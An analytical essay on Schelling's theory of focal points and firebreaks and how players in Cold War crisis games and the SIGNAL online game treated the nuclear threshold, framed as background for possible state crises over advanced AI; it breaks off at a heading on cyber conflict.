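# Clear lines in Cold War crisis games and in AI crises

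## What are focal points, thresholds and firebreaks?

In the 1950s and 1960s, theorists of limited war argued that two hostile states can keep a conflict from growing, even when they cannot negotiate, if both can see a line to stop at. Two such lines were the first use of a nuclear weapon and the crossing of a national border. Would a crisis between states over advanced artificial intelligence have similar lines, and how much more dangerous would it be without them?

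A limited war is one in which each side holds back some of what it could do, by leaving certain weapons unused or certain territory alone. The Korean War of 1950–53 is the standard case. These limits need some sort of agreement, which is hard to reach during a war. Enemies have few ways to communicate and little reason to trust each other's messages. A government that offers to negotiate may look too eager for peace, and one that wants its enemy to fear a wider war has a motive to refuse. The economist Thomas Schelling therefore asked what rivals can settle through their actions, without explicit negotiation. He called this process tacit bargaining. He gave his answer in an article, *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (1957), and then in a book with a chapter of the same name, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

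### Coordination without communication

Schelling began with people who have no conflict. A couple lose each other in a department store without having agreed on a place to meet. Each has to guess where the other will go, knowing that the other is guessing too, so each looks for a place so obvious that both will be sure it is obvious to both. Such a place is a focal point, an outcome people settle on without communicating because each expects the other to expect it.

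He put puzzles of this kind to a few dozen people, a sample he called unscientific. Asked to name heads or tails and match a partner, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails. Asked to meet someone in New York with no place or time arranged, a majority chose Grand Central Station and nearly everyone chose noon. The answers that worked were conspicuous and unique. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one and met nobody.

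Players could still match when their interests diverged. In one version of the coin puzzle, two heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, two tails paid the reverse, and a mismatch paid nothing. Sixteen of 22 A's chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 B's, who would have preferred tails. In another game, one player proposed the letter R just before the organiser cut off communication, and both sides knew it was the only proposal the other player had heard. Eight of the nine players who received the proposal chose R, although it paid them $2 and their best letter would have paid $5.

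The map problem turns this into a small war. Two commanders hold positions at different points on a map that shows roads, buildings and a river. Each wants as much land as possible, and each wants to avoid a fight. Without communicating, each draws the line that his troops will occupy. If the lines overlap, the armies clash. If the lines leave an appreciable gap, the position is unstable and the armies clash anyway. Fourteen of 22 players on one side and 14 of 23 on the other drew their line exactly along the river, so a pair picked at random would have matched there about 39% of the time. Players who ignored the river did dreadfully. Fifteen of them drew fourteen different lines, and of the 56 possible pairs among them only one matched. (The printed counts do not quite agree: fifteen others, split eight and seven, implies 21 players on the second side and a match rate of 42%.)

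Roads were weaker focal points than rivers because there were more of them. A player who settled on "a road" still had to guess which one.

The river beat every alternative by a very wide margin, but about three in five randomly matched pairs would still have ended up fighting. The players also had no troops to lose, and their instructions told them that the opponent wanted to avoid a clash, which real commanders can only hope is true. The result is therefore good evidence of where an agreement will form if one does, but much weaker evidence that one will form. Schelling likewise thought the analysis showed where to look for the terms of a tacit agreement but added little to what was known about how likely one was.

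Schelling argued that focal points matter even when the parties can talk, as governments usually can. An American Economic Association article on focal point research reports the opposing view, that they mean nothing once negotiators can communicate, since people who can telephone each other don't need a default meeting place such as Grand Central Station. In Schelling's example, two people may bargain freely over how to split $100 until a bell rings at midnight, and they get nothing if their claims are incompatible at that moment. Changing an offer takes some minimum time, so there is a last moment at which either can do it. Each player acts at that moment without seeing the other's final offer, and neither can respond. The open negotiation therefore ends in a tacit game, and a player who likes that game's focal point can refuse everything else and wait. The argument assumes a hard deadline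 and identical rules for both players, which few diplomatic crises have.

Schelling also had a more ordinary reason to think that focal points still matter when the parties can talk. A negotiator who retreats from a demand of 60% to one of 50% can plausibly stop there. If he retreats to 49%, the other side will expect him to keep sliding. Similarly, everyone expects an army that falls back to a river to make a stand at the bank. If it gives up the bank, nobody knows where it will stand next.

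### From the map to the battlefield

The main armies of the Second World War did not use poison gas against each other. Schelling did not think the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned its use, explained this restraint, since several of the signatories freely broke other promises. He thought the treaty gave the two sides an agreement they could choose to keep as long as the enemy kept it too. He also asked whether they could have reached a different understanding without talking, such as allowing gas only against soldiers, only for the defending side, or only after a warning. Some of these rules might have been fairer, but unlike "no gas", each raised further questions about how much and where, and neither side could guess which rule the other would propose.

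In the Korean War, both sides observed geographic limits. American aircraft did not bomb across the Yalu River, the border with China, and China and North Korea did not attack American bases in Japan or the port of Pusan. The 38th parallel became a focus for the stalemate, although it was only a line of latitude and armies had crossed it in both directions before the front settled near it. The main alternative was the peninsula's narrow "waist". An army that stopped there would have had a shorter line to defend, and its enemy would have had some reason to believe that it meant to stop there.

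The other great limit in Korea was that neither side used nuclear weapons. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) excerpts at length, Schelling treated this limit the same way as the one on gas. "No nuclears" needs no explanation, but "some nuclears" raises the question of why ten and not eleven, or why only airfields and not bridges. Once a government has accepted one target as special enough to justify a nuclear strike, it will find a second that is nearly as compelling.

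The Korean War is mixed evidence for a shared line against using nuclear weapons. In *Escalation and the Nuclear Option* (1965), Bernard Brodie, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, gave a different explanation for why the United States did not use them. It had few bombs. Its planners underrated what the bombs could do to targets such as bridges, and they wanted to save the stockpile because they suspected that Korea was a feint before a Soviet attack on Europe. Allies also objected, and only their objections have much to do with a shared line. Even so, when President Truman told reporters that his government had been considering the bomb, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington to argue against it, and Brodie noted that few people found this odd. People already thought nuclear weapons were different, whether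 or not that belief was why the United States didn't use them.

### What gives a limit its authority

By the late 1950s, nuclear weapons were small enough for troops to use on a battlefield, and some strategists argued that these weapons were just another form of artillery. Schelling replied that they were considering only the weapons' effects and not how enemies find limits. For example, the land a hundred miles north of the border between Iran and the Soviet Union is much like the land a hundred miles south of it. The border still mattered in war because there was no other obvious place to stop, even though no law obliged Moscow to treat a small incursion as a different kind of war. If Western troops had crossed it without a dramatic Soviet response, both sides would have understood that Soviet territory was now open to a gradually expanding war.

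He concluded from cases like this that limits have to be qualitative and discrete. Nuclear weapons come in a nearly continuous range of sizes, and armies can use them on a nearly continuous range of targets. Because a government can draw a line at any point in that range, it has no reason to expect its enemy to pick the same point. The growing variety of small weapons made the line at zero more important, because it made every line above zero harder to defend.

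On this view, a limit holds because of the expectations attached to it. Commanders stop at a river because of what they believe the other side will conclude if they cross, not because the river is impassable. So an arbitrary line can hold, and a line can fail overnight without any physical change. Schelling expected the main inhibition on nuclear weapons to disappear with their first use in a limited war. Herman Kahn, the strategist who co-founded the Hudson Institute, was slightly more hopeful. In a passage from *On Escalation* (1965), which the Hudson Institute reproduces in a collection of his remarks, he guessed that it would take two or three uses to wear the barrier down, and that escalation was more likely to run out of control at the second or third use than at the first.

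Schelling proposed a game to illustrate this. Several people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons. They may restrict the size of the weapons, the targets, the rate of fire or who is allowed to use them, in as much detail as they like, or they may write "no nuclear weapons" or "no limits at all". Everyone wins a prize if they all write the same thing, and nobody wins anything otherwise, so a player gains nothing by writing a wise or humane limit that the others don't write.

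Schelling reported no results from the exercise, but he predicted that people who wrote simple, all-or-nothing limits would find partners and that people who wrote anything else would find few or none. He did not claim that a limit which wins the prize would hold in a war. The exercise gives words such as "simple" and "obvious" a testable meaning. But simplicity alone can't explain why people would choose "no nuclear weapons" over "no limits at all", which is just as simple. In Schelling's account, the tradition of non-use favoured abstention.

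He left no checklist, but four properties recur in his examples, and they can serve as tests of any proposed line.

A good line is discrete, meaning that crossing it is a distinct act rather than a little more of what was already happening. The United States sent equipment to the French in Indochina but no troops. Schelling thought it could have added air support and still have been understood to be stopping there, but that if it had sent a few ground troops, no one would have believed in a limit on their number.

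It is also unique, in that no other line nearby has an equal claim, just as a single house stands out among many crossroads.

Both sides must be able to recognise it. Each has to see the line, know that the other sees it, and be able to tell when someone has crossed it. A cap on the size of nuclear weapons does badly here. Brodie reports the standard objection that an enemy could misjudge the size of an explosion, or pretend to, and answer with something larger. (He was not much impressed by it, because it left open whether the enemy would want to.)

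Finally, a clear line has precedent behind it, such as an earlier agreement, an old boundary or a record of past restraint. The Geneva Protocol provided a precedent for not using gas. The 38th parallel was a poor line by most military standards, but it was on everybody's map and had divided Korea since 1945.

Any limit that does well on these tests is a clear line, or threshold. A red line, by contrast, is a line that one side declares, with a threat attached to crossing it. A government can announce a red line anywhere it likes, but whether the line works as a threshold depends on how the other side interprets it.

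### Firebreaks, ladders and slices

In forestry, a firebreak is a strip of cleared ground that keeps a fire from spreading. In strategy, it is a gap between two kinds of conflict, above all conventional and nuclear, that is meant to keep one from escalating into the other. Alain Enthoven, a US Defense Department official, seems to have brought the word into nuclear strategy. Brodie knew of no earlier use, and singled out a speech that Enthoven gave at Loyola University in Los Angeles on 10 February 1963. The idea was older than the word, and Brodie had written in 1959 of a "vast watershed of difference" between using nuclear weapons and not using them. Kahn quoted Enthoven's definition, "a recognizable, qualitative distinction that both combatants can recognize and agree upon", and added that other recognisable limits existed but none so clear or so easy to define.

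Firebreaks vary in width. *Nuclear-Conventional Firebreaks and the Nuclear Taboo* (Watts, 2013) calls a firebreak wide when a country's leaders are very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. It also notes Kahn's later view that there could be more firebreaks within a nuclear war, such as sparing the two homelands or sparing cities.

Advocates of the firebreak wanted the Western allies to build up conventional forces in Europe, so that weakness would not force them to use nuclear weapons. Brodie accepted that the distinction between conventional and nuclear war was real but thought it unwise to rely on it so heavily. One of his objections was that a firebreak works only if the enemy believes in it too, and Soviet theorists apparently did not. He thought that was lucky. The Soviet leaders backed down fast in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Brodie inferred that they saw any fighting as extremely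 dangerous. If they had trusted the firebreak, they might have let the crisis go further. He also pointed out that China entered the Korean War after watching the Americans fight for five months without nuclear weapons.

If Brodie was right, the more firmly both sides trust a clear line, the safer they may feel fighting just below it. He inferred Soviet motives from Soviet behaviour, so the Cuban case is weak evidence. But the mechanism is plausible, and it casts doubt on the claim that more clarity always means less violence.

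Kahn's best-known contribution was the escalation ladder, a list of 44 "rungs" that runs from mild disagreement to all-out nuclear war. According to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965), it starts at an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and ends at "spasm war", in which a nation fires everything it has. Six thresholds divide the rungs into seven groups. The lowest group, according to Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon*, consists of gestures and solemn declarations, and above it is the "Don't Rock the Boat Threshold". Nuclear weapons first appear at rung fifteen. In the Pocketmags edition of the same article, the historian Lawrence Freedman counts almost thirty ways of using them from that rung upward. Kahn did not think real crises follow the rungs in order. The Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) stresses that he offered the ladder as an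 aid to understanding, not a template.

A threshold is different from a rung on Kahn's escalation ladder. Kahn said the ladder's main lesson was how many "relatively continuous paths" lead from a small crisis to a general war. A threshold is a visible break in such a path. Without a break, a conflict can grow through small steps, none of which looks like a decision to escalate. This is escalation drift, and it can happen without ill will on either side. In salami tactics, one side deliberately advances in steps too small to justify a response to any one of them. A state that would go to war over a province may not go to war over a village, and it may then face the same choice over the next village. A clear line, such as a river that troops must not cross, helps the defender because the attacker can't violate it gradually.

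### Crisis games and AI crises

The superpowers never fought a nuclear war, so there is no wartime record of how their leaders would have acted at the nuclear threshold. Crisis games are the nearest substitute. In these games, teams acting for governments decide moves in an invented crisis, and a control team reports the results. Schelling helped design and run a well-known series of them. Joshua Pollack's *Thomas Schelling* (Arms Control Wonk, 2017) describes three-day games held under Pentagon auspices at Camp David between September 1961 and October 1963. Attorney General Robert Kennedy was the most senior official to take part in them, and the first four concerned Berlin. Players in such games know that nobody will die, which limits what their choices can prove, but many of these players might have had to make such choices in a real crisis.

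An AI crisis is a confrontation between states over the development, theft, sabotage or use of advanced AI. Such a crisis has three obvious candidates for a clear line. The first is a capability milestone, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. The second is the size of a training run, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The third is the acts that states might take against each other's AI projects, from stealing a model to bombing a data centre.

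## Did players in Cold War crisis games stop at clear lines?

A crisis game can show where players stop only if they are free to go further. Schelling complained that in RAND's earlier games "the limits were always decided in advance". He and Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built games in which the teams had to find the limits as they played.

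Military planners continued to set limits in advance for decades. Records at the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US documents, describe Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held from 7 to 11 November 1983. Before it began, NATO's supreme commander in Europe decided to reduce the level of nuclear exchange between the two sides, "Blue" and "Orange". The exercise ended on the last morning, after the staff had simulated the use of nuclear weapons. It therefore can't show how far two teams free to make their own decisions would have gone, or what they would have done next.

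Michaels (2024) points out in *Politically unthinkable?* that war plans have a similar gap. Planners want to know what to do once a leader has decided to use nuclear weapons, so their scenarios assume that decision. Michaels thinks this is why nuclear use is common in scenarios even though no government has used nuclear weapons in the dozens of wars and crises since 1945, from the Berlin blockade to the war in Ukraine. The relevant games here are those in which somebody had to make the decision.

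### Two Cold War Games at RAND

In the mid-1950s two divisions of RAND each built a simulation of world politics, and both called it the Cold War Game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reconstructs both games from the archives. The mathematicians wanted to test strategies, so they wrote fixed rules and left the players as little judgment as possible. Each player represented a centre of power, and together they managed nineteen countries with simple five-commodity economies on boards that everyone could see. In one early round the United States and the Soviet Union began by using hydrogen bombs, and the third player, an invented Middle Eastern power, then occupied them both. The final round covered about two years of game time and ended when atomic war broke out.

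The social scientists thought the design ridiculous. They played their own version four times between February 1955 and April 1956, with almost no fixed rules. Regional specialists acted as members of governments, and three senior American diplomats joined them for the last round, which lasted all of April. Each team gave its move secretly to the referees, who could pass it on, leak part of it or spread something false. The referees also decided how foreign governments and publics reacted. A "Committee on Nature" added events that no government controls, such as a famine or the death of an important person, before the teams moved again.

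In one sequence, the Soviet team modernised its forces but made no openly aggressive move, and pressed its case through trade, culture and diplomacy. In response, the European members of NATO refused to spend heavily on defence until they were convinced that the new weapons and tactics made sense. The American and European teams then began to question the whole plan for a war in Europe, partly because they were more aware of how many people an atomic war there would kill. After long discussions, the allies worked out conditions under which the United States might share nuclear weapons with the Europeans.

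The players did not use nuclear weapons in any of the four rounds. W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, described a "sense of crushing responsibility" among them. People who had called for bold policies in print became cautious when they had to make policy in the game. Emery argues that this version's realism engaged the players' emotions, and through them their moral intuitions, while the mathematicians' abstractions suppressed both. He concedes that self-interest is at least as plausible a motive for the restraint.

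The comparison is suggestive, but the two games differed in almost everything, including who played, what they knew about each other's moves and what the rules rewarded. The mathematicians' rules set the damage from a hydrogen-bomb attack in advance. An attack destroyed 50% of the target's capital, 30% of its population and 30% of its forces if nobody had hit the attacker earlier that year or the target the year before. In other cases the losses fell to 30%, 15% and 15%. A country that fired first therefore did nearly twice the damage of one that fired back. This gave players a good reason to open with hydrogen bombs, whatever they felt.

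The social scientists' record has the opposite weakness. In the sequence above, the Soviet team gave nobody a reason to use nuclear weapons. If the players never came near the nuclear threshold, four rounds without nuclear use are weak evidence of how strong it was.

### Pauly's 26 games

Davison took leave from RAND to teach at MIT, where he ran a version of the social scientists' game that caught Bloomfield's attention. Bloomfield then directed his own in 1958–59, about a crisis after the Polish government collapsed. The Joint War Games Agency ran similar games for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services. Players could be very senior. The CIA's *JCS Political-Military Game, EPSILON 1-68* (1967), a memorandum about a game planned for January 1968, lists an ambassador and several generals and admirals among those who intended to take part. The deputy director of Central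 Intelligence had signed up for the team representing the top of the US government.

The main study of these records is the political scientist Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), which examined 26 political-military games that Americans played between 1958 and 1972. Only some of the opponents had nuclear weapons. The records are unusually full because the players met after each game to argue over what they had done. They are also unusually open because, as Ludvik (2019) explains in *Article Review 120*, government censors cared much less about what officials had decided in an invented war than about the capabilities of real weapons.

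Players used nuclear weapons in only two of the 26 games. According to Emery's summary of the study, players held back whether or not their opponents had nuclear weapons, and even when a nuclear strike would have given them a tactical advantage.

There is some reason to treat the players' behaviour as evidence of how people act in real crises. During the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, a Defense Department official who had played in Schelling's games a few months earlier, remarked that "this crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". Of 77 people who had played at MIT, 50 reported "extreme" or "intense" emotional involvement. These facts suggest that players took the games seriously, but do not show that they would have made the same choices with real cities at stake.

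To find out why the players had held back, Pauly then searched the records for five kinds of argument against nuclear use and counted the games in which each appeared. The table gives the counts as Ludvik reports them.

| Reason | What players would have to say | Games in which it appears | Games in which it is the only reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The enemy would retaliate | 12 | 5 |
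| Practicality | The military situation does not require nuclear weapons | 9 | 1 |
| Reputation | Allies, the public or other governments would condemn us | 8 | 0 |
| Ethics | Using them would be immoral | 3 (Ludvik later says 2) | 0 |
| Precedent | Breaking the tradition of non-use would do lasting harm | 1 | 0 |

Ludvik's main objection is that these numbers can't show whether reputation, ethics and precedent can each stop a player alone or matter only when another reason is present. Pauly treats all five reasons as forces that can work alone or in combination, but only deterrence and practicality ever appear alone, and practicality does so in only one game, SIGMA I-64.

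The counts also imply that at least seven of the 26 games contain none of the five reasons. The reasons appear 33 times in all, including six times in games with only one reason. The other 27 appearances are in games with two or more, so there are at most 13 such games and at most 19 games with any of the reasons. The games with none may include the two in which players did use nuclear weapons. In others, the record may be thin, the players' remarks may be ambiguous, or nobody may have discussed nuclear weapons because the crisis never called for them.

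Ludvik suspects something like this of POLEX I, the earliest game in the sample. Pauly's appendix describes it only as a Polish crisis. Such a crisis could have grown into a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but Soviet troops could also have crushed a disobedient ally without NATO intervening, as they did in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. If the game went that way, it is unsurprising that players didn't use nuclear weapons. "24 out of 26" therefore overstates how often players reached the nuclear threshold and stopped. Finding the true number would require going back to the records of each game.

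Ludvik also found about a quarter of the coding decisions debatable, though not necessarily wrong. Two of his examples, DETEX and EPSILON 72, are the games most relevant to Schelling's theory.

### DETEX and EPSILON 72

Bloomfield's *DETEX* (1965) reports on a set of exercises on naval weapons in crises, one of which was DETEX. According to the record, its designers tilted the game towards nuclear use by trying to "maximize the attractiveness and minimize the risk of employing small tactical weapons". The American team still did not use them, because its members could not see at any point how nuclear bombing would deter further attack.

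This is about as close as the Cold War games came to an experiment on the nuclear threshold. If only fear of retaliation held players back, they should have been more willing to use nuclear weapons in a scenario that reduced that risk, but they were not. However, the designers thought the risk was low, and the players may not have agreed. The players also said they thought the weapons would not work, which would be a reason not to use them even without a clear line. Pauly coded the passage as ambiguous, and Ludvik thinks practicality would have been a reasonable label.

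No player in EPSILON 72, military or civilian, saw "any real role for nuclear weapons" in the limited fighting in the game. The players also doubted that political leaders would use such weapons even in a larger war. According to the account of the game, nobody would "stand up" and say that the conflict would not escalate after a first use, or that if it did, the United States would end up with any political gain worth having.

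Pauly coded this passage as deterrence. Ludvik would have added practicality, since the players began by saying that they had no use for the weapons. If DETEX and EPSILON 72 were both counted under practicality, and neither was already counted there because of another passage, practicality would rise from nine games to eleven, almost as many as deterrence. The count for precedent would not increase.

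The EPSILON 72 passage fits Schelling's argument better than either label suggests. The players worried that they could not name a point above zero where the exchange would end, which was Schelling's objection to "some nuclears". This differs from simple deterrence, the belief that the enemy will hit back. The players stayed at zero partly because they could see no second line beyond it. The lack of a later stopping place was part of what they feared, so fear and the threshold are not competing explanations in this game. This is only one passage from one game, but it comes from people who had just had to think the problem through.

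### What happened after the first use?

In the two games where Americans did use nuclear weapons, they did so when US troops faced serious defeat, and the participants regretted it afterwards. One of them said it was disturbing to realise that "a handful of men" in two countries could decide the fate of hundreds of millions. For a theory of limits, it would be more useful to know whether the two sides found a new place to stop than whether they felt remorse. Proud Prophet, which the Pentagon ran in 1983, provides much more evidence on that question, although most of what is publicly known about the game comes from people's memories.

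Schelling proposed the game in November 1981 to Caspar Weinberger, the US secretary of defense. The game was meant to test existing war plans, especially those for defending NATO, under the stress of a crisis. War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article by Frank Jones of the US Army War College, gives the fullest outline of it. Play began on 13 June 1983 and ran around the clock on twelve days within a seven-week period. Several hundred people took part. Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General John Vessey, secretly made the highest-level decisions while stand-ins acted for them, and Schelling directed the control team.

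The Defense Department has released the after-action report, but with heavy redactions and without its findings. Jones therefore draws the story of the war mainly from three other sources: a book by Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game as it happened; a 2022 interview, 39 years after the game, with Phillip Karber, who helped create it and stood in for Weinberger; and a long New York Times article by the journalist William Langewiesche.

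By these accounts, the war began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital, and NATO needed four days to work out who was responsible. Warsaw Pact armies then invaded. NATO's line held, but only barely in the north, and the Soviet side used chemical weapons on NATO air bases to keep aircraft away from its tanks. When the invaders began to break through, Weinberger ordered limited use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team responded with similar strikes to stop reinforcements from reaching the front.

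The front then stabilised, which gave the two sides a chance to stop. Instead, they moved on to longer-range nuclear weapons, which wrecked ports and bridges across western and central Europe, and then to strategic weapons against military targets, which also damaged cities. Both teams explained their actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Finally Weinberger ordered a general nuclear attack, and the war killed half a billion people.

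The American players had assumed that the Soviet team would accept a ceasefire after a limited strike. In Schelling's terms, they were counting on a focal point just above the nuclear threshold, but the Soviet team did not see one there. According to War Room, the after-action report remarked that signals one side considers "simple and clear" are hard for the other to understand, which fits this reading. Brodie warned that a firebreak works only if the enemy believes in it, and this applies equally to any line that a government hopes to find after the first explosion.

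Proud Prophet is weaker evidence of how rivals would behave than its death toll suggests. The American team followed NATO's actual doctrine, which moved from direct defence to deliberate escalation to general nuclear response. A team following that sequence will end in general nuclear war unless something interrupts it. Americans also played the Soviet team, using Soviet war plans as US experts understood them, so its readiness to use biological and chemical weapons reflects what Americans expected of Moscow. The game is strong evidence that the plans of 1983 contained no point at which escalation would reliably stop, but it does not show that two governments free to depart from their plans would have failed to find one.

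The game may not have been one continuous war. *Proud Prophet and how nuclear wars end* quotes a passage in which Weinberger picks up a red telephone each day to discuss different scenarios that Schelling had put forward. These included limited tactical strikes, attempts to destroy the enemy's leadership and a pre-emptive American attack. NATO's nuclear forces took part in only some of them. If that is right, the war that Jones describes may have been one of several. Jones's version is strengthened by its reliance on two named participants, but too much text is missing from the released report to settle the matter.

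Pauly's five categories cover only nuclear use, so his counts can't show whether players respected borders. Proud Prophet provides a little evidence. Jones writes that the continental United States and the European part of the Soviet Union stayed untouched until the last stage, but his own list of targets complicates this claim. Before that stage, the fighting had reached Hawaii and Alaska, and NATO had struck a naval base at Baltiysk and an air base near Kaliningrad, both on Soviet soil in Europe.

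The players spared the main body of each country for a while, but they did not treat the other side's legal border as a limit. This fits poorly with Schelling's theory, because a legal border is easier to identify than a "main body" and should have made the better line. Kahn's idea that belligerents might spare each other's homelands within a nuclear war fits somewhat better. The players observed that limit through several rounds of nuclear strikes that ruined much of Europe, but it failed when the American team reached the last stage of its doctrine.

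An observer of Proud Prophet might have expected escalation to stop at two places: the stable front after the first exchange and the edge of the two homelands. The second held for some time. Taken literally, then, Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear war games* (2024) goes too far when it argues that once a government works nuclear weapons into a conventional war, "there is no natural breakpoint at which escalation can stop". But neither place held to the end, which matters more to anyone who plans to fight a limited nuclear war.

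In both of the games in Pauly's sample that went nuclear, and again in Proud Prophet, the Americans crossed the nuclear threshold when their side was losing on the ground. Three cases are not many, but they suggest that governments are most likely to respect the threshold when doing so does not mean accepting defeat, and that counting peaceful outcomes from milder scenarios overstates how well it holds.

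### Was it the line or the fear?

The players mostly stopped where Schelling's theory said they would, but they almost never cited tradition, the reason he might have hoped for. In the lecture reproduced in *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech*, he gave a "taboo" a large part of the credit for sixty years without nuclear war. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had already noticed and deplored this taboo in 1953. Precedent comes up in one of the 26 games in Pauly's records.

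Scholars disagree about what the scarcity of moral arguments means. Ludvik takes it as evidence against a nuclear taboo, since officials who felt one would have talked about it. Pauly once presented the research in a seminar under the title *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, and he still holds that players were sensitive to whether nuclear use was appropriate. Emery doubts that what players said is a good guide to why they acted, because people are bad at explaining their own decisions. He adds that the professional language of nuclear strategy made moral concern sound naive, so players with moral doubts had good reason to present them as doubts about tactics.

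Emery's point applies to precedent as well. Players can stop at a focal point without defending it. The people who told Schelling that they would go to Grand Central Station were not honouring a tradition of meeting there. A team can treat "no nuclear weapons" as the obvious place to stop and spend the whole debriefing on what the Soviets would have done if it had gone further. The tradition of non-use was also young, 13 years old at the first of these games and 27 at the last. The near-absence of precedent from the records is therefore weak evidence against Schelling's theory. It is no evidence for the theory either, because we would expect the same silence from players who had never thought about the line.

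The reasons players did give are more informative. Reputation came up in eight games, and worrying about it makes sense only if other people see nuclear use as a special kind of act. An ally who regarded a small nuclear shell as a large conventional one would have no reason to be outraged by its use. Players who worried about outrage were therefore relying on a line they believed others could see. Michaels, summarising Pauly, adds that some players held back because they thought the president was against nuclear use. In those cases the limit depended on what players expected somebody else to accept, which is close to what Schelling had described.

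A commander who avoids nuclear weapons because he thinks ordinary bombs will do the job better is not observing a limit. Michaels thinks scholars define such practical reasons too narrowly, because they ask only whether a nuclear weapon is the right tool for destroying a target. He would also ask whether it is a sensible means to the political goal, and he believes that for most goals the idea of using one never comes up. If he is right, many of the quiet games in Pauly's sample stayed quiet because officials wanted things that nuclear weapons could not get them, rather than because of a line or fear.

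Fear of retaliation is the most common reason in the records, but it does not explain why players also held back against opponents who had no nuclear weapons. According to Emery's summary, practicality and reputation kept players from nuclear use when deterrence was not operating. (Some fear may have remained, since an opponent without nuclear weapons can have an ally with them.) Fear of retaliation also does not explain why players stopped at nuclear use in particular. Conventional attacks can also provoke retaliation and lead to a wider war, and in several of these games troops were already fighting. Players may have treated nuclear use as different in kind because it crossed a clear line, or because nuclear weapons usually do far more damage. Only a case like DETEX, where the weapons were small, begins to separate these two explanations.

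Stanford University undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s were much less cautious than the officials and strategists in Pauly's sample. The difference between nuclear and conventional weapons was surely just as obvious to the students, which suggests that being easy to see is not enough to make a limit hold. The officials probably also had a better idea of what would happen if they crossed it, or more practice at feeling responsible for the consequences.

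The most defensible reading combines the two explanations. Fear of retaliation, or of a war with no stopping point, gave players a reason to hold back, and the threshold marked where to stop. The Cold War records cannot show how much each contributed, because the games differed in their scenarios, opponents and players all at once. Separating the two effects would require games that differ only in the weapon, or only in the enemy's ability to strike back.

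## What happens in games when the line is blurred or missing?

Some recent games differ only in the weapons players have. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) analysed 425 plays of SIGNAL, an online game. In 209 plays, the nuclear powers' only nuclear weapons were large, while in the other 216 they also had small ones. If small nuclear weapons blur the line between conventional and nuclear war, players who have them should cross it more often.

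### Small nuclear weapons in SIGNAL

Reddie and Goldblum recruited players through a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each game, three players ran invented countries on a map of hexagons for five rounds. They scored points for building towns and bases, gathering resources and losing as little territory as possible. Two of the countries had nuclear weapons. A high-yield weapon permanently destroyed six hexagons and a low-yield weapon destroyed one. An electromagnetic-pulse weapon disabled whatever a player had built on one hexagon.

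Strategists have argued about small nuclear weapons since the 1950s. Supporters think they give a government a credible threat. Critics think that a weapon that kills fewer civilians is easier to justify using, and that an enemy can't tell whether an incoming missile carries a small warhead or a large one. To compare the game with a more familiar method, Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed 208 people, who advised the leader of a fictional country through three incidents: a rival's plan for a military base nearby, a cyberattack of unknown origin and a nuclear threat.

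Converted from regression coefficients into percentages, the results are as follows.

| Outcome | Large weapons only | Large and small weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Game: any nuclear use | 73% | 73% |
| Game: any nuclear use, leaving out the last round | 61% | 66% |
| Game: use of a high-yield weapon | 71% | 69% |
| Survey: recommended any nuclear use | 33% | 64% |
| Survey: recommended a high-yield weapon | 33% | 20% |
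| Survey: nuclear use was the top recommendation | 9% | 15% |

In the game, small nuclear weapons made no detectable difference to nuclear use. Players knew which round was the last and could strike then without fear of retaliation, so Reddie and Goldblum repeated the analysis without that round. The gap in nuclear use widened to five points, which could still be chance. With so few games, the analysis could have missed even a real difference of eight points in overall nuclear use.

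In the survey, the share of people who recommended nuclear use was almost twice as high among those who had small nuclear weapons. Reddie and Goldblum write that these respondents were about three times as likely to use nuclear weapons, but that figure compares odds, not probabilities. Part of the increase may have come from the number of options, because respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, and those with small weapons had three nuclear options while the others had one. The difference in top recommendations is smaller and could be due to chance. Small weapons seem to have had more effect on whether respondents thought nuclear use was worth considering than on whether it was their first choice.

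Small weapons also seem to have replaced large ones, but nearly all the evidence for this comes from the survey, where recommendations of a high-yield weapon fell from 33% to 20%. The fall in the game was too small to be meaningful by itself. This replacement would be reassuring if small nuclear strikes reliably did not lead to larger ones. The published analysis of SIGNAL doesn't show whether that is true, because it counts whether players used each kind of weapon, not how the exchange grew afterwards.

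The most surprising result is that players used nuclear weapons in 73% of SIGNAL games, compared with two of the 26 Cold War games that Pauly studied. SIGNAL's players competed for points alone in a web browser, with no colleagues to persuade and no debriefing to face. In that respect, the game is more like the one that RAND's mathematicians built than the one that its social scientists played. Experience did not obviously restrain players either, since games with more players who reported a background in national security had more high-yield use. Because players crossed the nuclear threshold so often, SIGNAL is poorly suited to studying what weakens a threshold.

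The game also kept the nuclear threshold easy to see. Every nuclear card had the word "nuclear" in its title, and nuclear cards had their own colour on the back, so opponents could tell that a player was preparing a nuclear weapon, though not which one. Some players proposed agreements not to use nuclear weapons first. Small nuclear weapons therefore blurred the difference in harm between nuclear and conventional weapons, but not the difference in kind. If people respond to the kind of weapon and not its size, as Schelling thought, the two sets of games should look alike, and they do. But players crossed the line so often that the games provide little evidence about what makes it hold.

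### Is there a line in cyber conflict?

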